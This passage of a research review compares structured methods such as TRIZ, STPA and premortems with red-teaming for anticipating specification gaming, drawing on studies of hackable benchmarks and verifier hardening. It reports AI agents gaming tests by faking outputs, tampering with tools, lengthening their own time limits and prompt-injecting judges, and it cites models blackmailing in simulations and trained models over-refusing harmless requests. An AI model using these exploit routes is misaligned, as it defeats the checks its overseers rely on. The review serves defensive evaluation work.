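| Newer case | Older relative | What the older case would have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up benchmark answers online | GenProg deleted the files holding the correct answers and got full marks | Flaw class: the optimizer can reach the answers |
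| A research agent lengthened its own time limit | GenProg wrote programs that slept, because sleeping didn't count as computing time | Flaw class: the optimizer can get around the limit |
| Goblins | A model rewarded for cheerful text steered every story to a wedding party | Flaw class: the reward model has a favourite subject |
| A simulated humanoid slid along on its hips | A six-legged robot turned over and moved without using its feet | Route, with a different body |
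| Agents coordinated before the Hugging Face attack | An agent that set training tasks apparently favoured the learner whose success it shared | Flaw class: agents with a shared reward may cooperate |

The older case supplied the route only where the two environments were alike. Where they differed, it supplied the flaw class, and the analyst would still have had to find the new resource. A list made in 2018 could include "the optimizer may reach the answers", but not searching the web for a copy of the benchmark, because optimizers had no web access then. The general entries seem to stay useful, while the specific ones go out of date. An analyst reusing an old list should go through the resources again whenever an agent gains a new tool, a new permission or other agents to work with.

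The number of steps is a harder problem. Falling over takes one step, but the Hugging Face attack took several: a channel for messages, control of an internal system, a second channel, a way out to the internet and then the attack itself. Sequences multiply like the cells of a morphological grid, so ten possibilities at each of five steps make 100,000 sequences, too many to write out in full. Listing the possibilities for each step separately takes only 50 entries. But that list helps prevent an attack only if blocking one entry breaks the sequence, and OpenAI's patch to the first channel lasted only days.

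## Do the methods find more than unaided thinking?

Nobody appears to have compared these methods with unaided thinking on an AI specification. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people designed products, looked for security threats or listed hazards, and from a few systems in which a language model follows a similar procedure. Many of these studies compare one method with another, so they don't show whether either is better than unaided thinking.

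### TRIZ in design experiments

*Influence of the type of idea-generation method on the creativity of solutions* (Chulvi, González-Cruz and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which 16 teams of three designed an office table for working both seated and standing. The participants were experienced designers or people on a doctoral design programme. Seven teams used TRIZ's contradiction matrix, and seven used SCAMPER, a list of questions such as what the designer could combine, enlarge or leave out. One team brainstormed and one had no instructions. Each session lasted an hour, including ten minutes to explain the method, and each team submitted one design. Six judges rated how unusual each design was (novelty) and how well it met the requirements (utility).

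| Method | Teams | Novelty | Utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 1 | 0.836 | 0.549 | 1.385 |
| TRIZ matrix | 7 | 0.404 | 0.683 | 1.087 |
| SCAMPER | 7 | 0.279 | 0.693 | 0.972 |
| No method | 1 | 0.247 | 0.479 | 0.726 |

The paper reports that the choice of method had a significant effect on novelty, but the one brainstorming team accounts for about three-quarters of the variation between groups in that test. The difference between the TRIZ and SCAMPER teams alone is borderline (p is about 0.06 in a t-test that allows for their unequal spread). One very unusual table also raises the TRIZ average from 0.36 to 0.40.

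Chulvi and colleagues accept that one brainstorming team is too few to draw conclusions from, but their conclusion that any method beats none also rests on one team that used no method. That team's table was less novel than all seven TRIZ tables but more novel than three of the SCAMPER tables. Ten minutes may also be too short to learn the TRIZ matrix.

The experiment also doesn't show how many ideas each team had, because it rated only the one each team picked as its favourite. A developer listing gaming routes needs the rejected ideas too, because an optimizer may try any of them.

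Other experiments suggest that TRIZ improves some aspects of idea generation at the expense of others. In *Experimental Assessment of TRIZ Effectiveness in Idea Generation*, Vargas Hernandez, Schmidt and Okudan Kremer (2012) found that some measures improved with TRIZ and others got worse, and concluded that the best method depends on the outcome wanted. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of Selected Cognitive Aids*, by the same three researchers and a colleague, tested TRIZ, sketching and a Smartpen, a digital pen for keeping notes, on students in a work-design course at Penn State. TRIZ did best on novelty and the Smartpen on the number of ideas.

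Unusual ideas help in anticipating gaming because a developer has probably already blocked the familiar routes. They help less if they replace ordinary ideas instead of adding to them. Suppose there are 20 working routes for gaming a specification. An unaided analyst names 8, and a second analyst using TRIZ names 7, including 3 that the first missed. The TRIZ analyst has lower recall (35 percent against 40), but the two lists together cover 11 routes, or 55 percent. A trial should therefore measure what a method adds to an unaided list as well as which list is longer.

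We shouldn't expect these results to transfer neatly from tables to reward functions. In *Testing creativity enhancing techniques*, Becattini and Cascini (2017) warn that the setting, the participants' background and attitude, and the choice of design task dramatically affect such experiments. Livotov notes in *Enhancing engineering creativity with automated formulation of elementary solution principles* that few researchers have compared structured ways of generating ideas.

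### AFD and the Ford engine

The evidence for AFD consists mostly of case reports. In typical cases, such as Kosse's furnace door and the bubble-making ship, one team used the method once and no other team tried the same problem without it.

One of the more detailed reports concerns a Ford truck engine. The whole powertrain sometimes oscillated slowly when the engine was idling or on cruise control. *The experience of the Anticipatory Failure Determination (AFD) method* (Proseanic, Tananko and Visnepolschi, 2000) describes a task force that asked how to produce such an oscillation on purpose. Engineers in many fields create oscillations deliberately, so the team could collect the standard ways of doing it. It listed seven, including positive feedback, resonance, an unstable control system and two nearby frequencies that beat against each other.

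The team next checked whether the engine contained everything each of the seven needed. It did for almost all of them, so the check eliminated very little. The team made more progress by noting that the fault occurred only when nobody was controlling the engine by hand, which pointed to the automatic control system. Tests then showed that the system's corrections arrived too late and amplified the oscillation they should have damped. The procedure took a month.

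Proseanic and colleagues report that AFD greatly reduced the time spent brainstorming, but they had no second team to compare with. They also say the team could not have missed any possible mechanism, because it had identified all the standard ways to produce the effect, but a list of standard ways may not include every way. Two of the three authors worked for AFD's vendor, Ideation International.

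Even taken at face value, the case is weak evidence about prediction, because the oscillation had already happened and its timing gave the team its best clue. A developer writing a list before training has no such clue. The seven hypotheses were also closer to flaw classes than to routes. "An unstable control system" names a kind of weakness, and the team had to measure the engine's signals to find which delay caused the fault. The paper calls the fault a classical instability problem in control engineering terms, so a control engineer might have suspected it without AFD.

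### Lists of threats and hazards

Security engineers have a closer equivalent to a list of gaming routes. In STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, they draw a diagram of a software system and check it for six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, denying having taken an action, disclosing information, blocking a service and gaining unauthorised privileges.

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students in computer science apply STRIDE. They counted the valid threats found per hour, the incorrect threats listed and the real threats overlooked. The last two counts correspond to false alarms and missed routes. The students listed mostly valid threats but overlooked more than they found. The study had no unaided group for comparison, so STRIDE may still have helped. But it does show that beginners can miss a lot even when a method gives them a neat set of categories.

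The order of the steps also seems to affect what people find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two threat-analysis techniques in industry, one that considers risk early and one that considers it late. The study found no difference in productivity or in how soon participants found high-priority threats. But participants who considered risk early found twice as many high-priority threats and worked out detailed attack scenarios. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner. A trial that counted only entries per hour would not detect this difference in the priority of the threats found.

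A gaming route's priority would presumably depend on how easily the optimizer could reach it and how much score it would earn. Analysts who considered both factors from the start might find fewer routes overall but more of the high-priority ones. They might also dismiss a route that turns out to be easy to reach.

Safety engineers have compared their methods more directly. FMEA starts from the parts of a system, while fault tree analysis starts with one unwanted event and works back through its possible causes. STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) examines which parts of a system give commands to which others, and how a command might be unsafe, for example because it comes at the wrong time.

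In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students apply all three methods to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students found the methods about equally easy to understand and use. STPA yielded a larger number of different safety requirements than the other two methods, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that it takes longer for analysts with little or no experience. This experiment also didn't test anyone working without a method.

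STPA's questions carry over fairly naturally to specification gaming if we treat the score as a command. "Could the controller give this command when it shouldn't?" becomes "Could the verifier award the score when the task isn't done?" For the robotic claw, the answer might be "yes, if the judges see only one side of the ball". The experiment included nothing like this illustration, but it does suggest that the choice of method matters, since students given the same systems but different questions came up with different amounts of material.

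### Imagining that the project has failed

The inverted question in AFD resembles a premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. Psychologists have tested this idea without TRIZ's other tools.

Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the premortem, wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He cited *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), which found that people explained events more fully when told that the outcome was certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future mattered much less. But a fuller explanation isn't necessarily more accurate, and the participants' reasons couldn't be checked against true causes because the events were imagined.

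Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) compared a premortem with other ways of criticising a plan, such as listing its pros and cons. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. That could help a developer who is too sure of a reward function, but the developer could lose confidence without finding the flaw.

These results give AFD some indirect support. Asking "The agent got a perfect score without doing the task; how?" may well produce more answers than asking "Could the agent cheat?" The experiments don't show how many of the extra answers would earn the agent a perfect score.

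### The missing branches

A structured list can also make people too confident. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked them what share of failures each branch accounted for. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Another group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism.

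People who saw the full diagram assigned 39 percent of failures to those three branches and 7.8 percent to "all other problems". People who saw the shorter diagram should therefore have put about 46.8 percent under "all other problems" if they noticed what was missing, but on average they put 14 percent there. That category gained only about a sixth of the missing branches' 39 percent, and the rest went to the branches that people could see. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing, and asking people to think about the diagram's completeness helped only partly.

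The same could easily happen with a list of gaming routes. The kernel benchmark's table of 12 routes had no place for a reference that was slow from the start, or for a program that just calls PyTorch's own operation. Yet the table looks complete because it has a cell for every combination of row and column. A colleague reviewing it might estimate the remaining risk from the routes it lists, much as the participants did with the car.

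The experiment shows that a reviewer's feeling that a list is complete is poor evidence that it is. A better check is to have someone write their own list before they see the first one. The experiment doesn't show that making a list leads people to find fewer causes, because the participants were estimating shares on a diagram somebody else had drawn, not searching for missing causes.

### Language models running the methods

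A language model can work through all 40 principles, or every cell of a grid, without getting tired. It can also repeat the exercise as often as a researcher likes, which makes comparisons much easier to run.

AutoTRIZ, which Jiang and Luo introduced in 2024, automates the basic TRIZ procedure. The user describes a problem, and the system works through the contradiction matrix to propose solutions. Jiang and Luo compared its output with worked examples from TRIZ textbooks. This tests whether the system can follow the method, though its language model may have seen those examples in training. Agreement with a textbook also doesn't show that TRIZ improved on the ideas the model would have had without it.

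*An AI-Guided Framework for making TRIZ and C–K More Accessible* (Seyedi, 2026) describes a procedure that gives the human more control. ChatGPT guides the user through a series of questions based on TRIZ, and the user can change or reject its answers. Seyedi argues that asking a model directly for solutions often produces generic or repetitive ideas. A model asked directly for ways to game a specification might likewise repeat familiar examples such as the boat and the claw. The thesis applies the procedure to problems such as non-slip footwear, compact sanitation and driver safety. These case studies show that people can use the procedure, but not that it finds more than a direct request would.

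InvThink is the system with the most thorough measurements, although it isn't based on TRIZ. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, have a model list the harms its answer could cause, work out their consequences, set itself constraints to prevent them, and only then answer. One of their tests, TRIDENT, contains 2,652 harmful requests that tempt a model to break professional ethics in law, medicine or finance. Three other language models rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. Averaged over three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the ratings were:

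| Prompt | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 3.22 |
| Reason step by step | 3.21 |
| Explicit safety instruction | 2.62 |
| List harms before answering (InvThink) | 2.19 |

InvThink is the best evidence here that structure can add something to ordinary thinking. Reasoning step by step made almost no difference on average, so InvThink's improvement didn't come just from giving the models room to think. InvThink also did better than a general safety instruction of similar length. In simulated companies where a model had a motive for blackmail or worse, its prompt reduced harmful actions from between 4 and 7 percent of trials to 2 or 3 percent.

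Kim and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the list is about harms. They rewrote 23,063 training examples so that the model listed positive goals instead, kept the prompts and the amount of text the same, and trained one copy of a model on each version. Both copies passed every TRIDENT safety check, but both also refused 98 percent of the harmless requests in another test. Since both had learned to refuse nearly everything, the comparison can't show whether listing harms works better than listing goals. That leaves the most important comparison for AFD unsettled, because AFD depends on inverting the question.

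Longer lists helped only up to a point. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of lines of inverse reasoning from 1 to 11, a 72-billion-parameter model did best with between 5 and 9. A 32-billion-parameter model peaked at between 2 and 5, and its performance then declined slightly. Kim and colleagues suggest that too many safety considerations may contradict one another. Such contradictions are less of a problem for a developer who tests each entry separately than for a model that has to act on all of them at once.

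None of the three main benchmarks tests specification gaming. The study also scored the models' answers rather than their lists of harms, so it doesn't show what share of the real harms a model named or how many of its entries were false alarms. A model could write a poor list and still answer more cautiously because it had been prompted to think about harms.

However, the paper's own training reward can be gamed. During reinforcement learning, it depends only on how safe the final answer looks, so a model can score well by refusing everything. Kim and colleagues recognised this risk and found that their trained model refused 36 percent of harmless requests, or 32 percent with a penalty for needless refusals. The earlier training examples also encouraged refusal, so it isn't clear how much of it came from the reward. Still, an analyst who asked "How could the model get a high score without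 being helpful?" would probably have thought of refusal within a minute.

A similar design could test gaming directly. Researchers could write new specifications, plant several flaws in each, and ask the same model to list gaming routes in three ways: with a plain request, with a request to think for longer, and with AFD's steps. If all three answers had the same length limit, researchers could compare the share of planted flaws each list found (its recall) and identify false alarms by trying to run each entry. Recall would cover only the flaws people thought to plant, so unplanned routes that worked would need a separate count.

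### Hazard analysis for frontier AI

Researchers have started to adapt structured hazard analysis to the most advanced AI systems, mainly to look for severe harm to society rather than flaws in a particular score. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review ten techniques from other industries. They strongly recommend risk taxonomies, partly because these can feed into other techniques. They also recommend the fishbone method, in which the analyst starts from a harm and repeatedly asks how it might occur, but only "encourage" the use of STPA. They advise companies to combine several techniques and say that even a combination won't be sufficient without testing the models themselves. They base their judgements on a review of how the techniques work, not on a trial of how many AI risks each one finds.

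*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) builds on a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how likely accidents are and how severe they would be. For a power network, an engineer can draw the generators, lines and breakers and combine their known failure rates. A neural network doesn't divide into parts like that, and it may fail in ways that no diagram shows. One of the paper's examples is that an AI system might develop ways to satisfy its objective that its designers hadn't anticipated, which is specification gaming, though the paper doesn't use that term for it.

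Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors work through a taxonomy of what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. The assessors then trace how each of these could lead to harm, and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is little past data. They also record their assumptions and evidence, which would let someone else check why they dismissed a risk. The list of what a system has access to is close to TRIZ's list of resources, and the recorded gaming cases suggest it is a sensible place to look. But the paper offers a framework and a workbook, which don't by themselves show that assessors find more risks with them than without them.

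*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published sketch of a safety case, an argument that developers could deploy an AI agent safely even if it tried to evade their controls. Mylius maps who controls what, lists unsafe control actions, and works out how some of them could occur. He reports that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and suggests that language models could do more of the work because the steps are explicit. To show that STPA made the difference, a second team would have to analyse the same safety case for the same amount of time without it.

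## How do the methods compare with red-teaming?

A developer can also look for gaming routes by red-teaming, in which people or models deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. The attacker receives the task and an instruction to earn the score without doing the work, and the real verifier checks whether the attempt passes. Each success is a working exploit, while routes that someone has only listed still need to be tested.

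But an attack reveals only the routes that the attacker tries. With the robotic claw, a red-teamer who fooled the judges by tossing the ball upwards might have stopped there, without trying to place the claw between the camera and the ball. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises on language models and found that participants with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder subjects may have gone untested. Participants were looking for harmful text, so these exercises are indirect evidence about specification gaming.

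Nobody appears to have asked one group to list ways to game a specification and another to attack the same specification, then compared what they found. But there is far more direct evidence about using red-teaming to find specification gaming than about using TRIZ or morphological analysis.

### An audit of terminal tasks

In a terminal task, an agent uses a computer's command line to do a job such as configuring a server or training a model, and a set of tests checks the result. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) took such tasks from five public benchmarks and instructed Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. In more than 40,000 attempts, the models found apparent hacks for 395 tasks. After a more thorough round of attacks on those tasks, the team confirmed that 331 were hackable and released records of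 3,632 gaming attempts.

Two other papers by overlapping teams report the same 3,632 attempts but different numbers of tasks. They are a paper by Zhong and colleagues and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

| Paper | Hackable tasks | Tasks examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 331 | 1,860 | 17.8% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 323 | 1,968 | 16.4% |
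| Zeng and colleagues | 409 | 1,860 | 22.0% |

The totals differ because 108 tasks appear in two of the benchmarks. The total of 1,968 counts those tasks twice, and 1,860 counts them once. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates from the hackable tasks but not from the total, so their share of hackable tasks is slightly too low.

The figure of 409 is harder to explain, and it is higher than the 395 tasks that showed any sign of gaming in the first round. Both later papers count 238 hackable tasks from SETA, the largest of the benchmarks, but the number from the other four rises from 85 to 171. Zeng and colleagues give no reason for the rise. The best figure to cite is 331 of 1,860, because Bercovich and colleagues show how they arrived at it.

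Even 331 is probably too low, since the attackers couldn't read the tests and may have missed ways to cheat. They also sometimes solved the task honestly despite the instruction to cheat, and an honest solution doesn't show whether the task is hackable. In the released attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 did this 42 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2 percent.

Most of the exploits were simple. In 62 percent of the gaming attempts, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but did no real work. In 29 percent it made up the expected output, and in 12 percent it replaced or altered the system's own tools (one attempt could fall into several categories). *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) notes that the released attempts include both serious exploits and non-serious hacks.

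A single task can also be gamed in several independent ways. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Agents passed by faking the required software packages, the running display process, or the tool that reports the resolutions. Blocking one of these exploits would have left the others open, so a red team that stops at its first success can give the developer a false sense of security.

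### Attack, repair, repeat

Zhong and colleagues responded to this problem with a procedure they call the hacker-fixer loop, which uses three language-model agents. It begins with a check that an agent called the solver can do the task honestly, and then repeats three steps:

1. The hacker gets up to three attempts to earn the score without doing the task, and can learn from its earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop stops and treats the task as robust.
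2. The fixer studies the successful attempt and changes the verifier to reject it. The fixer can also decide that the attempt was an honest solution and leave the verifier alone.
3. The solver tries the task honestly on the changed verifier. If it passes, the change stays. If it fails, the loop undoes the change and tells the fixer what went wrong.

Two additions help the hacker search more widely. It can read the verifier's code, although the agents the verifier will later check usually can't. Fixers working on different tasks also share their repairs through a common pool.

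The team ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then attacked the repaired verifiers with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro received a description of a publicly known exploit in some attacks and no hint in others. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that earned the score.

| Benchmark | Known exploits, before and after | No hint, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | 62% → 0% | 76% → 0% |
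| Terminal Bench | 50% → 39% | 39% → 17% |

The loop worked much better on KernelBench mainly because all of its tasks use the same verifier, so a repair found on one task protects the rest. The team measured success on only one task, multiplying square matrices, and that task's final verifier contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none of its own. The Terminal Bench figures cover 77 tasks whose tests mostly check different things, so the fixers could share only repairs to the common parts.

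The known exploits also came from different sources. Those for KernelBench came from people, trained agents and models from several companies. All eight for Terminal Bench came from human researchers and involved tampering with the software or environment the tests depend on. Zhong and colleagues think some human discoveries require creative leaps that agents don't yet make. This would explain why attacks without a hint, which resemble the loop's own attacks, fell by more than half on Terminal Bench while the known exploits fell by only about a fifth. The human researchers had found exploits that the automated red team had not learned to block.

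Some tasks had flaws that no change to the verifier could have fixed. In one, the agent has to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the test environment, this looks exactly like ordinary deletion. A developer could have discovered this without any attack by asking beforehand how the verifier would distinguish the two kinds of deletion.

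An attacker's failure to find exploits can be weak evidence that a task is robust. In one variant of the loop, the hacker couldn't read the verifier and the fixers shared no repairs. The loop labeled the KernelBench task robust after two rounds, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded with 52 percent of the known exploits, and Claude Opus 4.7 did as well as it had before any repairs.

### Moving the verifier out of reach

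In October, Zeng and colleagues published a stronger version of the loop. Before any attack, their system moves the verifier into a separate environment and copies in only the files the agent was supposed to produce. The loop then looks for the remaining weaknesses, and the fixer can also change which files get copied.

The team repaired the verifiers with a smaller model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and tested them with three stronger ones. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks:

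| What the attacker had | Original verifier | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Descriptions of eight known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation came from a general rule about where a verifier should run rather than from a particular attack, but it removed most of the danger from the known exploits. When the team ran the loop without separation, Opus 5 still succeeded in 82.0 percent of attempts with those exploits. This is some of the best evidence that naming a flaw class is useful even if nobody has worked out the routes for exploiting it. A developer who has written "the agent can change things the verifier relies on" can remove many routes with one design change, such as separation, which deletes several arrows at once on a causal influence diagram.

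It didn't stop an attacker who could read the verifier, because the files passed to the verifier can still make it give the wrong result. The loop was more effective when its hacker could read the verifier's code and search for such attacks. An Opus 5 attacker that could read the code succeeded 63.1 percent of the time after the full loop, compared with 91.2 percent after a version whose hacker couldn't read it. For an attacker given only the task, the success rates were 12.1 percent and 25.8 percent.

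Zeng and colleagues also tried a procedure closer to making a list. They collected up to 15 successful attacks on the separated verifier, then used them all to repair it once, with the same kinds of checks to protect honest solutions. Opus 5's attacks on the repaired verifier succeeded in 24.5 percent of attempts when it had only the task and in 83.3 percent when it had the verifier's code. Both results are clearly worse than the loop's, but the loop cost about six times as much per task ($1.45 against $0.24), so some of its advantage may come from the extra spending.

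Some attacks only become worth trying after a repair blocks an easier one, so an analyst who uses a list would have to go through it again after each repair. In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in astronomy software, and the loop's repairs included new tests. The hacker then disabled a comparison function that those tests borrowed from another library. When the fixer replaced the function, the hacker tampered with the replacement. In later attacks, the hacker made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early. Opus 5 beat the single repair, which had left the tests dependent on the borrowed function, in all three attempts, but it failed in all three against the loop's version.

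### A stronger attacker finds more

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how much the result depends on the attacker. The main experiment uses 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent fixes reported bugs in real software. Rajan counts a task as hackable if the attacker can write a fix that passes the tests but behaves differently from the project's own fix on at least one other input.

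Claude Sonnet 4 found such a fix for 11 tasks, or 22.4 percent. With the same prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three separate runs, an average of 57.8 percent. The three runs together found fixes for 35 different tasks, so a single run's recall, measured by task, was at most about 80 percent. A fourth run or a better model would probably find fixes for more tasks, which would lower that figure.

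A fix can differ from the original without being wrong. On average, the difference appeared on an input mentioned in the bug report for only 21.8 percent of tasks. Rajan also examined 873 attempts that had passed the tests and that other developers had used to train a coding agent. In 169 of them, the code behaved differently from the original fix on a case the bug report described. A model reviewer judged 60 of these to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. By Moya and colleagues' definition, the 60 count as gaming whether or not the agent meant to cheat, because the verifier accepted an incorrect answer.

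An attacker can also produce the intended solution by accident. When Rajan stopped showing Sonnet 5.5 part of the real fix, 31 percent of its passing "exploits" were the real fix. A red team therefore needs to reliably tell an exploit from a correct answer, just as an analyst needs to know what the specification was meant to achieve. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to make this distinction, then checked the first 49 supposedly hackable environments by hand and found no mistakes.

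Human review also misses exploitable flaws. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, spent 404 engineer-hours and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then made one attack on each of 100 sampled tasks from the new version and found 23 hackable. Roth and colleagues note that the maintainers of Terminal Bench also revised 28 of its 89 tasks after community review. However, the revised tests reject none of the four wrong solutions that Rajan found among accepted ones. Attacks succeeded less often on other benchmarks. The same kind of single attack worked on 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, and an agent that attacked 61 science tasks succeeded on none.

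### BenchJack, a checklist that attacks

BenchJack combines a list with a red team. Wang and colleagues reviewed past cases of gaming on benchmarks and grouped their causes into eight flaw classes:

| Flaw class | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the verifier share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Code execution in the evaluator | The verifier runs text from the agent as code |
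| Prompt injection of a judge | A judging model may obey instructions in the agent's answer |
| Weak string matching | An answer can pass just by containing the right words |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The verifier checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The score depends on results the agent could have changed |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require |

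The classes lead to a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. Some concern the design, such as whether the evaluation code runs outside the agent's environment. Another requires the designer to submit an empty answer to every task and see whether any of them scores above zero. For each input that the scorer reads, the designer should also ask "what if the agent controlled this?" An AFD analyst asks a similar question about resources.

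BenchJack automates the procedure with a coding agent. The agent first studies the benchmark's code and maps where its own output would reach the evaluator. It then goes through the eight classes and records each flaw it finds, with its location in the code and its severity. It writes an exploit and improves it until it earns as much of the score as possible. The exploit may use only information and actions that a model would have in a normal run, although the agent that writes it can read everything.

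Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten popular benchmarks covering software engineering, web browsing, desktop tasks and other work. It reported 219 flaws and earned nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked on only one group of tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or the entire benchmark. Isolation failures were fairly rare, but they were among the most damaging because one exploit could often pass every task.

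Repairs stopped the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, the number of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four of the repaired benchmarks. These four had sounder designs to begin with, including good isolation. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10 percent of their tasks were hackable, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any tasks in two of them.

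Like TRIZ's 40 principles, which came from patents, BenchJack's eight classes rest on the assumption that problems in new systems will resemble problems in old ones. BenchJack's task is easier because its sources and targets are the same kind of system. A benchmark designer can tell what to inspect from "isolation failure", whereas TRIZ's "do it the other way round" could apply to almost anything. But the narrower focus also limits what the classes can anticipate. The boat that circled in the lagoon had no access to files, and its behaviour fits only the class of evaluation logic gaps, which is too broad to have led anyone to predict that behaviour.

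The fact that all 219 flaws fit into the eight classes doesn't show that the classes are complete, because BenchJack was instructed to look for flaws in exactly those classes. Wang and colleagues also checked that the classes cover every incident they reviewed, but they derived the classes from those incidents, so full coverage is expected. A better test would be to sort incidents that came to light after they had fixed the list.

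The paper's main experiments also don't isolate what the list contributed, because they compare benchmarks before and after repair rather than BenchJack with and without the eight classes. A capable coding agent told only to "find a way to score without solving anything" might do just as well. Testing this would require running the same agent again without the classes.

The nearest available comparison is between BenchJack and the terminal audit. In the audit, Bercovich and colleagues found that 14 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0 were hackable, while BenchJack's exploit passed nearly all the tasks in an 89-task version of Terminal Bench. But BenchJack could read the evaluation code and attacked the benchmark as a whole, while the audit's agents worked on one task at a time without seeing the tests. The list may have helped BenchJack, but either of these advantages would also have helped.

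### How many kinds of exploit are there?

Other teams classify specification gaming differently. Bercovich and colleagues use 11 categories. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) extends an earlier classification to 54 types in 10 groups, including targeting specific test cases, manipulating time limits and adding excessive comments to make code look better.

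The counts of 8, 11 and 54 reflect different levels of detail, and none is the true number. A developer can work through eight classes in an afternoon but then has to invent the routes. The entries in the list of 54 types are closer to routes, but the list takes longer to check and more of it won't apply to a given specification. It is also more closely tied to coding, and most of it would be useless for a robotic claw.

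Deshpande and colleagues gave their list to Claude Opus 4.5, which used it to write realistic conversations with and without gaming, and three software engineers reviewed them. The resulting set, called TRACE, has 517 conversations, 249 of them harmless. The best detector tested, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 63 percent when it could compare conversations in groups and 45 percent when it saw them one at a time. F1 penalises both missed gaming and false alarms. TRACE shows that a list can be used to generate test material for monitors, but it doesn't measure whether the list helps anyone foresee a new exploit, because the gaming in it came from the list.

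### Filling a grid with attacks

A red team can have a high attack success rate but poor recall. Suppose a specification has ten working routes, and a red team succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts but uses the same route every time. Its attack success rate is 90 percent, but its recall is 10 percent because it found only one of the ten routes.

Quality-diversity search can avoid this by keeping the best solution of each kind, rather than only the best overall. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied it to prompts that make a language model give harmful answers. The search used a grid with categories of risk, such as criminal planning, along one side and styles of attack, such as role play, along the other. This is a morphological grid with two parameters, except that a computer fills the cells with attacks.

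According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the system starts each step by picking a stored prompt and a target cell. It rewrites the prompt to fit that cell and tries it on the model under attack. If the new prompt works better than the one already in the cell, the system replaces the old one. Borrowing from other cells helps because a prompt that works for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to work for another.

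Unlike morphological analysis, the search also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which combinations are impossible, so nobody can strike out one that would have worked. But if a cell stays empty, there may be no attack of that kind, or the search may have failed to find one.

A person still designs the grid. *Rainbow Teaming* acknowledges that its categories are fixed in advance, that the size of the grid limits how many prompts it can produce, and that the search requires a lot of computing power. *RainbowPlus* (2025) relaxes the size limit by keeping many prompts in each cell, but it uses the same two parameters. Both systems miss kinds of attack that fit no row or column, just as the garden grid missed the cotton wick.

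These systems search for harmful prompts, so they offer only indirect evidence about gaming. For GPU kernels, a similar search could take the 12 routes in the KernelBench table and look for a high-scoring program for each. It would have to try changing the reference's running time as well as the program's. It would also miss any routes that the table leaves out.

### What the attackers are told

A red team's instructions also limit its work. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including length, how narrowly they defined the subject and whether they contained examples.

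The team then tested some of these differences. It took five real sets of instructions and had a model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An automated attacker used each version to produce 100 attacks on each of five models, or 22,500 attacks in total. About 20,800 gave usable results:

| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Name a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
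| Name a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Name one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Include examples | 21.7% |
| Include no examples | 14.4% |
| Define the harm | 15.1% |
| Don't define the harm | 18.7% |

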